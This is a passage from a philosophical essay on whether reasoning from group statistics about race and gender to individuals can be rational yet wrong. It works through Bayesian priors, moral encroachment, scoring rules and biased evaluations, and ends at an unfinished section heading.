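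The fourth step covers automatic reactions as well as deliberate ones. Gendler cites experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, in which white students talked to either a Black or a white person and then named the colours in which words were printed while ignoring the words themselves. Those who had talked to a Black person did worse on average, and the more readily they associated Black people with negative words, the worse they did. Gendler infers that people who reject a stereotype still put effort into suppressing it.

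*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that such drawbacks are avoidable, because people store more associations than they activate and can arrange their surroundings so that the biased ones stay inactive. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* argues that forgetting the stereotypes altogether would not solve the problem, because someone who did not know them could not recognize when another person suffers from them. Neither reply helps with a woman who consciously counts heads and concludes that Franklin is probably staff.

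Some philosophers question the first step, which many people already reject in practice. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that most participants let insurers set prices by risk until they learned that the risk was correlated with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, and then rejected the use of the same figures. Gendler regards this as self-censorship with an epistemic drawback. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, argues that ignoring base rates can sometimes have an epistemic benefit. Matching one's beliefs to the evidence helps one learn about the actual world but may make it harder to learn what else is possible. A club member who always expects Black men to be staff might find it harder to imagine them as members. Basu has also turned to the merits of ignorance, in a forthcoming paper titled *In Defense of Knowing Less* (Claremont McKenna College, 2026).

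A related dispute in statistics is whether classical methods, which assign no prior probabilities to hypotheses, commit the base-rate fallacy. Dethier (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* that one version of the charge rests on largely undefended assumptions about what matters to us when we evaluate hypotheses. That defence is of limited use at the club, because a woman who wants her coat cares whether this man is staff, and the share of staff among people like him is plainly relevant to that.

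### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Suppose the woman had only thought that Franklin was staff and had not handed him her ticket. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, not only by what they say or do. Philosophers call this *doxastic wronging*, from the Greek word for belief.

Basu's main character is Spencer, a waiter who expects Black diners to tip worse than white ones. Spencer cites studies that report such a difference on average, claims to bear nobody ill will and insists that facts cannot be racist. Some philosophers would locate the wrong in the belief's effects, such as worse service, and others in its causes, such as biased evidence-gathering. Basu thinks both miss something, and describes Jake, a security guard who believes that a shopper named Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying. Jake despises his employer,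 so he lets her pass and behaves exactly as if he thought the purse was hers. Basu's intuition is that he has wronged her anyway, even if she never finds out, just as an affair can wrong a partner who never discovers it.

The example supports less than Basu needs, because the complaint against the woman in the club has to hold even if her evidence was good. Jake has no good evidence of theft, so Jada's complaint may simply be that he thinks her a thief without grounds. For cases where the evidence is good, Basu asks readers to assume from the start that Spencer seems to wrong his diners, and gives those who don't share this intuition little reason to adopt it.

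Spencer's evidence is also weaker than he supposes. If 30% of Black diners and 20% of white diners tipped badly, any given Black diner would still probably tip well. Spencer could justifiably have a slightly higher credence that a Black diner will tip badly, but he couldn't justifiably believe that this one will.

Basu writes about beliefs, but Babic and Johnson King note that if a belief can wrong someone, a credence presumably can too, to a greater or lesser degree. Doxastic wronging would then make Gendler's problem worse, because the woman might wrong Franklin merely by updating her credences correctly.

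### Raising the standard of evidence

Basu responds by denying that the belief was rational, appealing to *moral encroachment*, the view that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. This view builds on an older idea that practical stakes have the same effect. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, a diner who merely dislikes nuts can take the waiter's word for it, but a diner with a deadly allergy should not, even though both have the same evidence.

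According to Basu, a belief is justified only if its probability on the evidence meets a threshold, which can vary with what is at stake. A 90% chance of rain is enough to justify believing that it will rain, but a 91% chance that a Black man in a club is staff is not enough to justify believing that he is if the club has a history of excluding Black people. The threshold is higher in that case because the belief risks adding to the injustice.

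This account changes the threshold for outright belief but not the probability. A Bayesian can therefore accept the whole account, giving up the outright belief and keeping the credence of 0.91. Basu may want a stronger conclusion. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, counts her among the philosophers who doubt that demographic statistics can justify even a credence about an individual. The argument from thresholds does not establish that conclusion.

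A threshold also has the awkward consequence that the belief that a Black person is staff meets it more easily at clubs that exclude more people. If only one of the 500 guests were Black, the probability that a Black person was staff would be 50/51, or 98%. With 500 Black staff it would be 99.8%. As the ratio of Black staff to Black guests grows, the probability eventually passes any fixed threshold short of certainty.

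Basu is aware of the difficulty. She imagines Nathaniel, a visitor from the North who counts Franklin as staff while estimating how well staffed the club is. Nathaniel might reason that, since the South is so racist, his evidence that Franklin is staff is excellent. Basu holds that he still wrongs Franklin, that we resist such beliefs however high the probability, and that Nathaniel's belief would be unjustified even about a man who really was staff. But if no increase in probability would make the belief acceptable, the problem is hard to explain as a shortage of evidence. The threshold for justified belief could rise with the degree of exclusion, but it would then have to approach certainty and would amount to little more than a prohibition on the belief.

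### The possibility of an exception

According to Basu, the philosopher Sarah Moss holds that someone who reasons from a group to one of its members must keep in mind that this person may be an exception, and that overlooking this is both a moral and an epistemic failing. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) uses Franklin's story to introduce a similar view of demographic profiling, on which one must rule out the possibility of an exception before forming a belief.

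The figure of 91% implies that 5 of the 55 Black people in the building are exceptions, and no head count can rule out that Franklin is one of them. The woman would need individualized evidence, such as a uniform or a name badge, to settle that. A higher percentage would not help, so Moss avoids the difficulty about ever more exclusive clubs.

Moss applies the requirement to credences as well as outright beliefs, even though a credence of 0.91 that Franklin is staff already leaves 0.09 for the possibility that he is a guest. She holds that a credence, like a belief, can amount to knowledge or fall short of it, and she complains that many accounts of moral encroachment neglect this. When we estimate whether a tumour is cancerous, it is enough to know that we have grouped it with others in a way that captures the relevant causes. Bolinger cites Moss for the further claim that estimates about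 people must meet a higher standard, because people can choose to act differently from others in their group.

If Moss is right, Gendler's third step fails, because the statistics would not justify the credence that the argument needs. But it is unclear which credence should replace it. The woman's credences in "staff" and "guest" have to add up to 1, so lowering the first means raising the second, for which she has even less support. She could decline to settle on any number, but would still have to decide whom to ask for her coat. The appeal to choice also fits tipping or stealing, which are up to the person, better than it fits club membership. Whether a Black man in 1995 belonged to a historically white club depended largely on other people's choices.

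Critics have also questioned whether there is any general duty to consider exceptions. Most of our beliefs about strangers rest on what people like them usually do, so Moss needs to explain why the duty applies to beliefs about Franklin's job but not to beliefs about, say, whether he can read. The obvious answer is that the moral stakes differ, but this makes the view only as strong as moral encroachment.

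### Objections to moral encroachment

Critics of moral encroachment say that truth and evidence do not change with the stakes. In Basu's club, 50 of the 55 Black people are staff, however much a mistake would matter to Franklin. The stakes may give the woman a reason to look again or to keep her ticket in her hand, but those are reasons about what to do rather than what to believe. Similarly, the two diners in the nut example can agree on how likely the dish is to be safe and still order differently, because only one of them could die from eating it.

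Georgi Gardiner, whom Basu quotes, warns that moral encroachment would make justification depend on many social facts that seem irrelevant to it. Gardiner's alternative explanation is that statistics about a group may warrant a hedged belief, "he is probably staff", and people err when they drop the "probably". This error need not involve morality. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that the person knows this before the draw. Gardiner's explanation therefore gives no reason to object to a high credence that the guest is staff.

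Basu replies that beliefs are central to our relationships. She argues that every other part of life depends on complex social facts, so it would not be odd if justification did too. This makes the view less strange but does not show that it is true.

The idea that moral stakes affect justification is also hard to test. Defenders of practical stakes compare cases that differ only in the stakes, like those of the two diners. Basu argues that nobody can build such a pair of cases for the club, because a world without a history of racism would differ from ours in too many other ways. She takes this as a sign that moral stakes are distinctive, but it also means that they lack the kind of evidence that made practical stakes look relevant to justification.

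Another worry is that people would have to walk on "epistemic eggshells" around members of disadvantaged groups and be slow to believe anything about them. This could itself be unjust. If high stakes meant that we needed more evidence to believe a woman who reports a sexual assault, we would add to a long history of ignoring such reports. Basu responds that moral stakes can lower the threshold for justified belief as well as raise it, but doubts that any general principle can predict which will happen. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* examines racial generalizations where high stakes seem to make the resulting beliefs easier to justify. Without a principle that predicts the direction, we have to decide first whether a belief is objectionable and then adjust the threshold.

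### How far the statistic reaches

The woman's reasoning might be flawed for a reason unrelated to the stakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is whether it extends reliably to new cases. People who learn a statistic also form an idea, often without noticing, of the circumstances in which it holds, and they can be mistaken about those circumstances even if the statistic is accurate.

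Hear This Idea illustrates the point with dogs. Suppose that most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile. A friend asks whether to have her Dalmatian spayed, and you advise her not to bother, since it is almost certainly infertile already. The statistic is true only because owners have their Dalmatians spayed, so it does not apply to a dog whose owner is still deciding.

The link between being Black and being staff at the Cosmos Club depended on whom the club admitted and whom it hired. Someone who applied it to a university, or to the same club after its membership had changed, would repeat the mistake about the Dalmatian. The woman applied it in the club where it held, but she may still have applied it too broadly, because a Black member was giving a party that evening. If a party brought ten more Black guests into Basu's club, the share of Black people there who were staff would fall from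 91% to 50/65, or 77%.

Munton's objection applies to credences as well as beliefs, since a misapplied statistic supports neither. But it does not apply to everyone who draws the inference. Someone who knew exactly when and where the statistic held, and had counted that night's guests, would not be misapplying it and could still have a credence of 0.91.

*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) sets a stricter condition. Before using a pattern that involves race to predict new cases and choose a policy, one must explain why the pattern holds, check that the same conditions apply to the new cases and consider whether the policy will itself affect the pattern. If all the men seen in a room so far have been third sons, we have little reason to expect that the next will be, unless something explains the pattern, such as a meeting of a society for third sons. Heated copper expands under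 a much wider range of conditions. Patterns that involve race are more like the third sons, because they depend on social arrangements that can change. A policy can also affect the pattern used to justify it. When police search one group more closely for a crime, for example, they find more of it there and less elsewhere, and the new figures seem to justify the search.

Someone who cannot meet these requirements has no right to project the pattern, so the condition rules out a high credence as well as the belief. A Bayesian may find this too strict, because a person who does not know why a pattern holds can still divide their credence among the possible explanations and average the predictions, as the infant did when it could not tell whether the group or the clinic was the cause. The result will usually be more cautious than the raw statistic, but it need not be 0.5.

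The requirements are easy to meet at the Cosmos Club. Its history as a white club with Black attendants explains the pattern, and in 1995 Franklin was still one of very few Black members. A visitor who knew this could apply the statistic to the people in the lobby. She would also know that the pattern came from injustice, and that taking Black visitors for staff might discourage them from joining and so help preserve the pattern. Those are good reasons not to act on the statistic, but they do not make it less reliable.

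### Mistakes that fall on the same people

Bolinger grants that the woman's credence may have been high and asks what she was entitled to take for granted. To *accept* a claim, in Bolinger's sense, is to stop considering that it might be false and to rely on it when deciding what to do. Everyone has to accept some things that are less than certain. For example, someone who plans to buy groceries on the way home does not consider whether the shop has burned down.

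Bolinger describes two ways that evidence can justify accepting a claim. Some evidence, such as a reliable eyewitness's testimony, is strong enough to let us dismiss the alternative. If one company owns 90% of the buses in a town, that seems too little to hold it liable for a bus accident nobody saw. Testimony from an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time seems sufficient, even though the probability is lower. Statistics about groups are rarely strong in this sense. They can justify accepting a claim only in the second way, by making it so probable that becoming certain of it would not change what one ought to do.

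We can apply this test using the infant's threshold for recoiling. Let *d* be how bad it is to wait for someone in uniform when an attendant is already standing there, and *m* how bad it is to order a guest to fetch a coat. If a woman's credence that the man is staff is 10/11, handing him her ticket is worthwhile only if *m* is less than ten times *d*. If she were certain, she should hand it over whatever *m* is. When *m* is twenty times *d*, she should therefore wait at a credence of 10/11 but hand over the ticket if certain. Because these acts differ, she should not accept that he is staff.

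Bolinger concedes that mistaking a guest for an attendant once may be trivial. But a rule of treating every Black person in Basu's club as staff and everyone else as a guest would be correct for 545 of the 550 people, or 99%, and the five exceptions would all be Black guests. Everyone who follows the rule will mistake those same five guests for staff.

Such mistakes also happen outside the club. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* begins with a conference guest whom another diner takes for a waiter, and in another work Basu quotes Barack Obama on how common such experiences are for Black men of his age. Bolinger argues that, over a lifetime, these mistakes deprive people of chances to show authority or status, and so limit what they can do. Someone who knows that many others make the same inference has a stronger reason not to add to the pattern, even if her own contribution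 is tiny.

Bolinger tests the account on variants of the story. In one, a guest sees a man who looks like an attendant, knows that all attendants wear nameplates, and walks over to order a drink. The guest may accept that the man is staff, because if he isn't, the guest will notice the missing nameplate before the mistake does any harm. In another, Franklin wears a staff uniform as a costume to a Halloween party at a club whose staff are white. A woman who hands him her ticket does not wrong him, because he chose to wear the uniform that misled her, whereas nobody chooses to send a signal by being Black.

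The prohibition applies only to acceptance. Bolinger thinks people may often raise their credence in line with a well-chosen statistic, because someone with a high credence can stay alert to the chance of error. She adds that the choice of statistic needs defending, since Franklin also belonged to other groups, such as men in the club without a uniform. Ganya (2024), in *The credence of statistical generalisations should not categorically license outright rational belief*, makes a similar distinction in medicine, where a doctor may have a credence based on a patient's demographic group.

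A strict Bayesian could do without acceptance and weigh the costs each time. If *m* were only five times *d*, they would hand Franklin the ticket at a credence of 0.91 without accepting that he was staff. Bolinger's rule about acceptance would not prevent this. Franklin is protected by the size of *m*, and so by Bolinger's argument that the mistake is worse than it looks.

That case also exposes a gap in Gendler's fourth step. A woman who gives the insult its proper weight can keep a credence of 0.91 and still wait until she sees a uniform, and so treat Black and white men in evening dress alike. At the Cosmos Club, being both rational and equitable would have delayed her by a minute or two. Being both is harder when delay is dangerous. If a guest had collapsed and only the staff knew where to find a defibrillator, the same credence could give her a reason to run to a Black man first.

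## Mary and the university survey

The woman at the club could, in principle, have counted everyone in the building, but most statistics about groups come from samples, so a learner's prior can matter more. Babic and Johnson King imagine a newspaper report on a survey of 500 women and 500 men who work at universities. Of the women, 30% are faculty and 70% administrative assistants, and for the men the proportions are reversed. The survey was done competently, and you knew nothing about the subject before reading the report. Later that day you meet a new neighbour, Mary, who is about to start work at your local university, which is similar to those in the survey, but she doesn't say what her job will be. How confident should you be that she is faculty?

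The obvious answer is 0.3. It follows from a principle that many philosophers accept, which Babic and Johnson King call the *frequency-credence connection*. According to this principle, if x% of the group members sampled so far have a trait, and you know nothing else that bears on the next one, your credence that the next one has it should be x%. If the principle is correct, Gendler's conflict between rationality and equity arises here too. A neighbour who expects Mary to be an assistant may talk down to her, and also reinforces the association between women and low-status work.

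### Why the answer need not be 0.3

If you start with a Beta(a, b) prior for the share of women at universities who are faculty, your credence after the survey that Mary is faculty is (a + 150)/(a + b + 500). Your credence will match the observed frequency whatever the survey finds only if a and b are both zero, but that prior is improper and no coherent learner can hold it. Babic and Johnson King conclude that rationality can't require the frequency-credence connection.

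This shows only that the principle is not exactly right. A learner with a uniform prior ends up at 151/502, or 0.301, and Mary would hardly notice the difference. Their second claim, that rationality also permits priors far from uniform, matters more. Someone whose prior is equivalent to having met 300 women who were faculty and 100 who were assistants ends up at 450/900, or exactly 0.5. This person is coherent and updates by Bayes' rule, but does not expect Mary to be an assistant.

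The claim would not hold if Mary had been one of the 500 women in the survey and nothing distinguished her from the others. Your credence would then have to be 0.3. Babic and Johnson King accept this but think such cases are very rare, because we nearly always know something more about a person, such as where she lives or what she looks like. That reply is too quick, because Mary's address gives you a reason to depart from 0.3 only if it makes one job more likely than the other.

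### Scoring rules and the two kinds of error

To explain why anyone would start with 300 imaginary professors, Babic and Johnson King draw on a branch of epistemology that treats accuracy as the aim of belief. A *scoring rule* measures how inaccurate a credence is once the truth is known. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for assessing weather forecasts. If your credence that Mary is faculty is p, your penalty is (1 − p)² if she is and p² if she isn't.

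Under a good scoring rule, the penalty grows as the credence moves away from the truth, and it changes smoothly with the credence. The rule is also *strictly proper*, meaning that every coherent person expects their own credence to get a lower penalty than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper because someone with credence q expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² from adopting credence p, which is lowest when p = q.

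The Brier score is also symmetric, since a credence of 0.2 in a truth gets the same penalty as a credence of 0.8 in a falsehood. But you might think it worse to underrate a professor than to overrate an assistant. A strictly proper rule can reflect this asymmetry, but it needs careful design. The simplest approach, tripling the Brier penalty when Mary is faculty, produces a rule that is not strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would expect to do better at 0.75 and, after moving there, would expect to do better still at 0.90.

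One rule with all three properties sets the penalty at 0.2 − 1.2p⁵ + p⁶ if Mary is faculty and p⁶ if she is not.

| Credence that Mary is faculty | Brier penalty if she is | Brier penalty if she isn't | Asymmetric penalty if she is | Asymmetric penalty if she isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
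| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.5 gets the same penalty whichever job Mary has. Under the asymmetric rule, the credence with equal penalties is about 0.7. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, calls the equal-penalty credence the *risk-free credence*, by analogy with insurance, which removes risk by guaranteeing an outcome. The *epistemic risk* of any other credence is the area between the two penalty curves from the risk-free credence to that one. Under the Brier score, the risk of a credence of p is (p − 0.5)², so credences of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a risk of 0.09.

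Babic and Johnson King argue that, before any evidence arrives, it is reasonable to choose a prior that minimizes epistemic risk. On this view, someone who uses the Brier score should start with a prior that averages 0.5, such as the uniform prior, and someone whose risk-free credence is 0.7 should start with one that averages 0.7. Since many scoring rules are acceptable, rationality does not favor either person's prior, but moral considerations may.

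Judging that underrating a professor is the worse error does not by itself tell you to start above 0.5, because which error a scoring rule penalizes more can depend on the credences compared. The asymmetric rule in the table gives a larger penalty for underrating a professor at credences of 0.3 and 0.5, but the order reverses at the extremes. The penalty is 1 for being certain that Mary is faculty when she is not, and only 0.2 for being certain that she is not when she is. Babic discusses a rule with the opposite pattern and a risk-free credence of 0.42, and describes it as especially sensitive to low credences in truths. Babic and colleagues describe a rule with the same risk-free credence as *less* sensitive to that error. Either description can be right, depending on which credences one compares.

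The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead locates epistemic risk in the principle a person uses to choose among credences. According to *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Babic's review of Pettigrew's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this account also implies that rationality permits more than one prior. This conclusion therefore does not depend on the details of Babic's version.

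### How strong the prior has to be

An attitude to epistemic risk settles only the average of the prior, not how many pseudo-observations it contains, and that number largely determines what you will think of Mary. A Beta(7, 3) prior has an average of 0.7, but after the survey it gives 157/510, or 0.31. To end at 0.5 with the same prior average, you need 350 imaginary faculty and 150 imaginary assistants, the reverse of the survey's counts. (Babic and Johnson King present their prior of 300 and 100 as having an average of 0.7, but its average is 0.75.) Someone who worries about underrating women has a reason to start at 0.7, but needs a further reason to give that prior as much weight as 500 observations.

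Babic and colleagues state the general condition. If x of n women in a survey are faculty, the posterior estimate is above one half when (a + x)/(a + b + n) > 1/2, which simplifies to

a − b > n − 2x

The probability that a woman is faculty exceeds 0.5 only if imaginary faculty outnumber imaginary assistants in the prior by more than real assistants outnumber real faculty in the survey. The survey has 500 women, 150 of them faculty and 350 assistants, so the difference in the prior must exceed 200. The prior of 300 imaginary faculty and 100 imaginary assistants has a difference of exactly 200, so it gives a probability of 0.5.

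Even then, you would expect different things of Mary and of a man joining the same university. If you used the prior of 300 and 100 for men as well, your credence that he is faculty would be 650/900, or 0.72. With a uniform prior for men, it would be 0.70. To raise Mary's figure to 0.70, you would need a much more lopsided prior for women, such as 900 faculty and 100 assistants. Babic and Johnson King avoid the conclusion that Mary is probably an assistant, but Gendler worried about treating members of different groups differently, and a credence of 0.5 for Mary does not remove that worry.

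### What happens with a larger survey

The condition becomes harder to meet as surveys grow. If 30% of 100,000 women are faculty, the surplus must exceed 40,000. For each survey size, the table below gives the prior with an average of 0.7 that brings the estimate to exactly 0.5. The last column applies that prior to the original survey of 500 women.

| Women surveyed | Surplus that gives exactly 0.5 | Prior with an average of 0.7 (faculty, assistants) | Estimate after only 500 women |
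|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 350, 150 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,500, 1,500 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 7,000, 3,000 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 70,000, 30,000 | 0.70 |

A learner with the last of these priors would hardly respond to a survey that most people would find striking. Babic and colleagues, one of whom devised the original argument, object that such a person can no longer learn. They compare this person to a learner who starts from Beta(1000, 1000) and whose estimate is still near 0.52 after 100 straight heads. If that learner instead saw 19 heads and 1 tail, the estimate would be 0.504. The prior for the large survey has fifty times the weight of Beta(1000, 1000).

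Timing is also a problem, because you are supposed to choose a prior before you see the evidence, but the surplus you need depends on how many women the survey will include. If you choose a prior of 350 and 150 and the newspaper then reports on 5,000 women, your estimate falls to 1,850/5,500, or 0.34. To stay at 0.5, you would have to go back and choose a heavier prior in order to cancel the result.

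Babic and Johnson King say that for every permissible attitude to risk, some amount of evidence would bring the estimate below one half, and that a morally admirable person merely needs more of it. They also doubt that morality demands unlimited reluctance, because someone who refuses to ever think that a woman might be an assistant implies that there is something wrong with being one. Ignoring a real difference can also mean ignoring the injustice that produced it. They argue that we may be morally required to accept well-supported statistics, such as those on the imprisonment of African Americans, because we can't fight an injustice we know nothing about.

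These concessions make the view more reasonable but less ambitious. After seeing a survey of 100,000 women, a person who can still learn from evidence will expect Mary to be an assistant. Either morality allows that expectation, or the conflict between moral and epistemic demands has returned. In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue separately, from general principles about belief and justification, that complete harmony between these demands is implausible.

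### Is a moral prior wishful thinking?

It might be kinder to think that Mary is a professor, but that isn't evidence that she is one. Choosing a prior for moral reasons can therefore look like wishful thinking.

Babic and Johnson King reply that nobody can avoid making such a choice. The uniform prior also amounts to two imaginary encounters, one with a professor and one with an assistant, and on their account it reflects the view that the two errors are equally bad. That is a moral position too, and people who hold it should defend it. Babic calls the influence of practical concerns on epistemic risk "a feature of the account rather than a bug". A weather forecaster, for example, may reasonably worry more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm.

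The tornado example distinguishes caution from wishful thinking. The forecaster hopes there is no tornado, but caution raises the forecaster's credence that there is one. In Mary's case, caution and hope would shift her credence in the same direction, so it is harder to tell whether a person's credence is cautious or hopeful.

But caution can also change how someone acts without changing their credence, as it could have at the club. Mary's neighbour can think she is probably an assistant and still ask what she does before assuming anything. If the neighbour has already raised the credence because underrating Mary would be bad, and then takes special care when speaking to her for the same reason, the neighbour has counted the same moral consideration twice.

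A credence also affects decisions unrelated to the original moral concern. Someone who thinks each new female employee has a 0.5 chance of being faculty should regard $50 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if she is. If the survey's figures hold, the bet is worth $30, and anyone who buys it for $50 loses $20 on average. A university office that used the same credence to plan training for new staff would prepare for too many lecturers and too few assistants.

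The reply to the charge of wishful thinking shows that the uniform prior needs a defence, but not that the moral harm of error is the right basis for choosing a different prior. It also allows other people to choose a worse one. Someone with a prior of 100 faculty and 300 assistants could read a survey in which 70% of the 500 women were faculty and still estimate the probability that a woman is faculty at 450/900, or 0.5. Babic and Johnson King say that not every prior is permissible, but they do not settle the limits.

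Babic and Johnson King claim only that some people may decline to draw the inference, whereas Basu holds that the moral stakes can make a belief unjustified for everyone. They do not say that a neighbour who starts with a uniform prior and thinks Mary is probably an assistant is irrational. If that neighbour has no good reason for treating the two errors alike, they say the trouble is "simply that they are a jerk". This is enough to answer someone who says that the facts leave no choice, because a survey of 500 people still leaves a choice about whether to draw the inference.

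### When the records may be wrong

Babic and colleagues propose a repair that does not need a stubborn prior. They change the example to a study of 100,000 women and 100,000 men in junior investment-banking jobs. Evaluators recorded 30% of the women and 70% of the men as talented enough to become directors. The question is how likely it is that Alice, who has applied to your bank, is talented.

An evaluation is not the same thing as talent. In the same way, a person who would do well at law school may get a poor score on the admission test because of illness, anxiety or a disadvantaged education. Let θ be the true share of women who are talented, and let λ be the chance that evaluators record a talented woman as untalented. If they never make the opposite mistake, the chance that they record a randomly chosen woman as talented is

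φ = θ(1 − λ)

A large study gives a precise figure for φ but does not separate θ from λ. If φ is 0.3, it may be that 30% of women are talented and evaluators miss none of them, that 50% are talented and evaluators miss 40% of those, or that 80% are talented and evaluators miss 62.5%. The data are equally probable under all three explanations, so adding more women to the study would not help you choose among them. The infant had the same problem with the B adults and the clinic.

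The learner therefore needs a prior for each unknown. Babic and colleagues use Beta(7, 3) for θ and Beta(3, 7) for λ, so before seeing the study the learner expects 70% of women to be talented and evaluators to miss 30% of those. Neither prior is heavy. As the study grows with φ held at 0.3, each value of θ has to come with an error rate of 1 − 0.3/θ, and the posterior curve for θ becomes proportional to

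(1 − θ)²(θ − 0.3)²/θ³, for θ between 0.3 and 1

The average of this curve is about 0.56, and Babic and colleagues got 0.55 in a simulation of 100,000 women. A learner with the same prior who ignored the possibility of error would have arrived at 0.30. The uncertainty also remains large, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 even for an infinite study. The learner finds out less about talent from 100,000 noisy evaluations than from four perfect ones.

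Marchand and Jones (2026), in *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable binomial model*, study the same kind of product, without reference to talent, and give both factors uniform priors. When the observed share is α, the estimate of either factor tends towards (1 − α)/(−ln α) as the sample grows. For α = 0.3, that is 0.58. The learner's initial estimate was 0.50, so a study in which evaluators rated only 30% of women as talented raises the learner's estimate of how many women are talented. The estimate rises because, with a uniform prior on λ, the learner expected evaluators to miss half of all talented women and so to rate only 25% of women as talented.

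The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about errors. Babic and colleagues show that even errors that are probably rare greatly reduce the information the evaluations provide. If the learner expects evaluators to miss about 6% of talented women, and is fairly sure of this, the 100,000 evaluations are as informative as only 117 perfect ones. That is still enough to outweigh the Beta(7, 3) prior, and the estimate for Alice falls to about a third. If evaluators may also rate some untalented women as talented, the evaluations are less informative than two perfect ones, but the true share of talented women could then be below 30%.

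Babic and colleagues reply that they have not built the conclusion into the model. The prior on λ should reflect what people know about discrimination and bias in the workplace, and in a world that favoured women the same model would support the opposite correction. This knowledge is a better basis for a prior than the harm of insulting Alice, because it can be tested against evidence. For example, researchers could learn about λ separately by having evaluators rate identical work under male and female names. Babic and colleagues also assume that θ and λ are independent, though they acknowledge that women whom evaluators keep underrating may lose confidence and perform worse.

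As with Mary, Alice's estimate can be above one half and still be lower than a man's. Marchand and Jones's formula gives 0.58 for a woman and 0.84 for a man. If evaluators' only mistake is to overlook talent, at least 70% of the men must be talented. For the two groups to be equally talented, evaluators who missed no talented men would have to miss 57% of talented women. The records could be that biased, but the employer would need evidence of it.

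Babic and colleagues define θ as the share of women who would succeed under the same conditions as men, but the bank may instead want to predict whether its own biased evaluators will rate Alice highly. In that case, the relevant figure is φ, which is still 0.3. The repair also does little for Mary, because surveys rarely record a professor as an administrative assistant. After seeing 100,000 accurate job titles, a learner who started with a modest prior would again estimate about a 0.3 chance that she is faculty.

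### Surveys that confirm what people expect

So far the errors have been in the records, but researchers may also accept a result too readily. O'Connor, in *Do Scientists Accept Weak Evidence for Socially “Obvious” Theories?*, argues that this is common in research on social stereotypes. Philosophers of science have long debated *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Some argue that scientists should demand stronger evidence when a mistake could hurt people. O'Connor argues that scientists often accept weaker evidence when a hypothesis fits a negative stereotype.

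One of O'Connor's examples is the nineteenth-century anatomist Paul Broca, who believed that men were more intelligent than women and that the gap was widening. His evidence that it was widening came mainly from thirteen prehistoric skulls, which differed less by sex than modern ones did. Broca adjusted for body size when he compared the skulls of men of different races. But he would not attribute women's smaller brains to their smaller bodies alone, because he considered it known that women were a little less intelligent, so he was assuming what he wanted to prove.

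O'Connor does not think this requires unusual reasoning. Suppose a scientist publishes a claim once their credence in it passes 0.95, and some weak data are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A scientist who starts with a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) moves to about 0.96 (27 to 1) and publishes. One who starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.75 and collects more data. Many scientists defend this use of prior plausibility, because ignoring it would lead to more false claims being published. According to O'Connor, the fault is in the priors, which social learning has distorted before the research begins.

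This affects what a reader should conclude from a report like the one about Mary. Babic and Johnson King point out that if you doubt a study or a newspaper, your evidence is only that someone reported the result. Suppose a report of a gap has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the gap is real and a 0.3 chance if it is not. The report then favours a real gap by 3 to 1. If researchers and editors relax their standards because the gap seems obvious, and the chance of a false report rises to 0.6, the same report favours a real gap by only 1.5 to 1. A reader who shares the stereotype will find it hard to correct for this, because the result will seem obvious to them too.

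How much to discount a study should depend on what it claims. A researcher's expectations can have little influence on a competent count of job titles, so O'Connor's argument gives only a weak reason to doubt that 30% of the women surveyed were faculty. It gives a stronger reason to doubt a study that measures women's talent, or one that infers from the job figures that women are less suited to research. O'Connor recommends that scientists apply uniformly high standards of evidence wherever research bears on social stereotypes, however plausible they already find the hypothesis.

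## A man and a woman who both performed surgery

Mary's neighbour knew nothing about Mary herself that was relevant to her job. Equal treatment is tested differently when two people have done exactly the same thing. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked participants which of two people, a man and a woman who had each performed surgery, was more likely to be a doctor.

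By Bayes' rule, the man is more likely than the woman to be a doctor if most doctors are men and some people who perform surgery are not doctors. About two thirds of doctors in the United States are men, and nurses can perform minor surgery, such as cutting out skin cancers. If only doctors performed surgery, both people would certainly be doctors, and their sex would make no difference.

### How evidence widens a gap before closing it

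Suppose that, before we hear about the surgery, we give the man a 2% chance of being a doctor and the woman a 1% chance (both figures are invented). Suppose also that performing surgery is equally strong evidence that each is a doctor. The table shows how the two credences change as that evidence gets stronger.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
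| 10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The man's odds are about twice the woman's in every row, but the gap between the credences grows until the likelihood ratio reaches about 70 and then shrinks. At a ratio of 50, someone who asks for help from anyone who is "probably a doctor" would ask the man but not the woman. At 5,000, they would ask either. Weak evidence about each person can make the gap wider than it would be with no evidence, but strong evidence nearly closes it without any appeal to fairness.

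### Condemning a judgment and then making it

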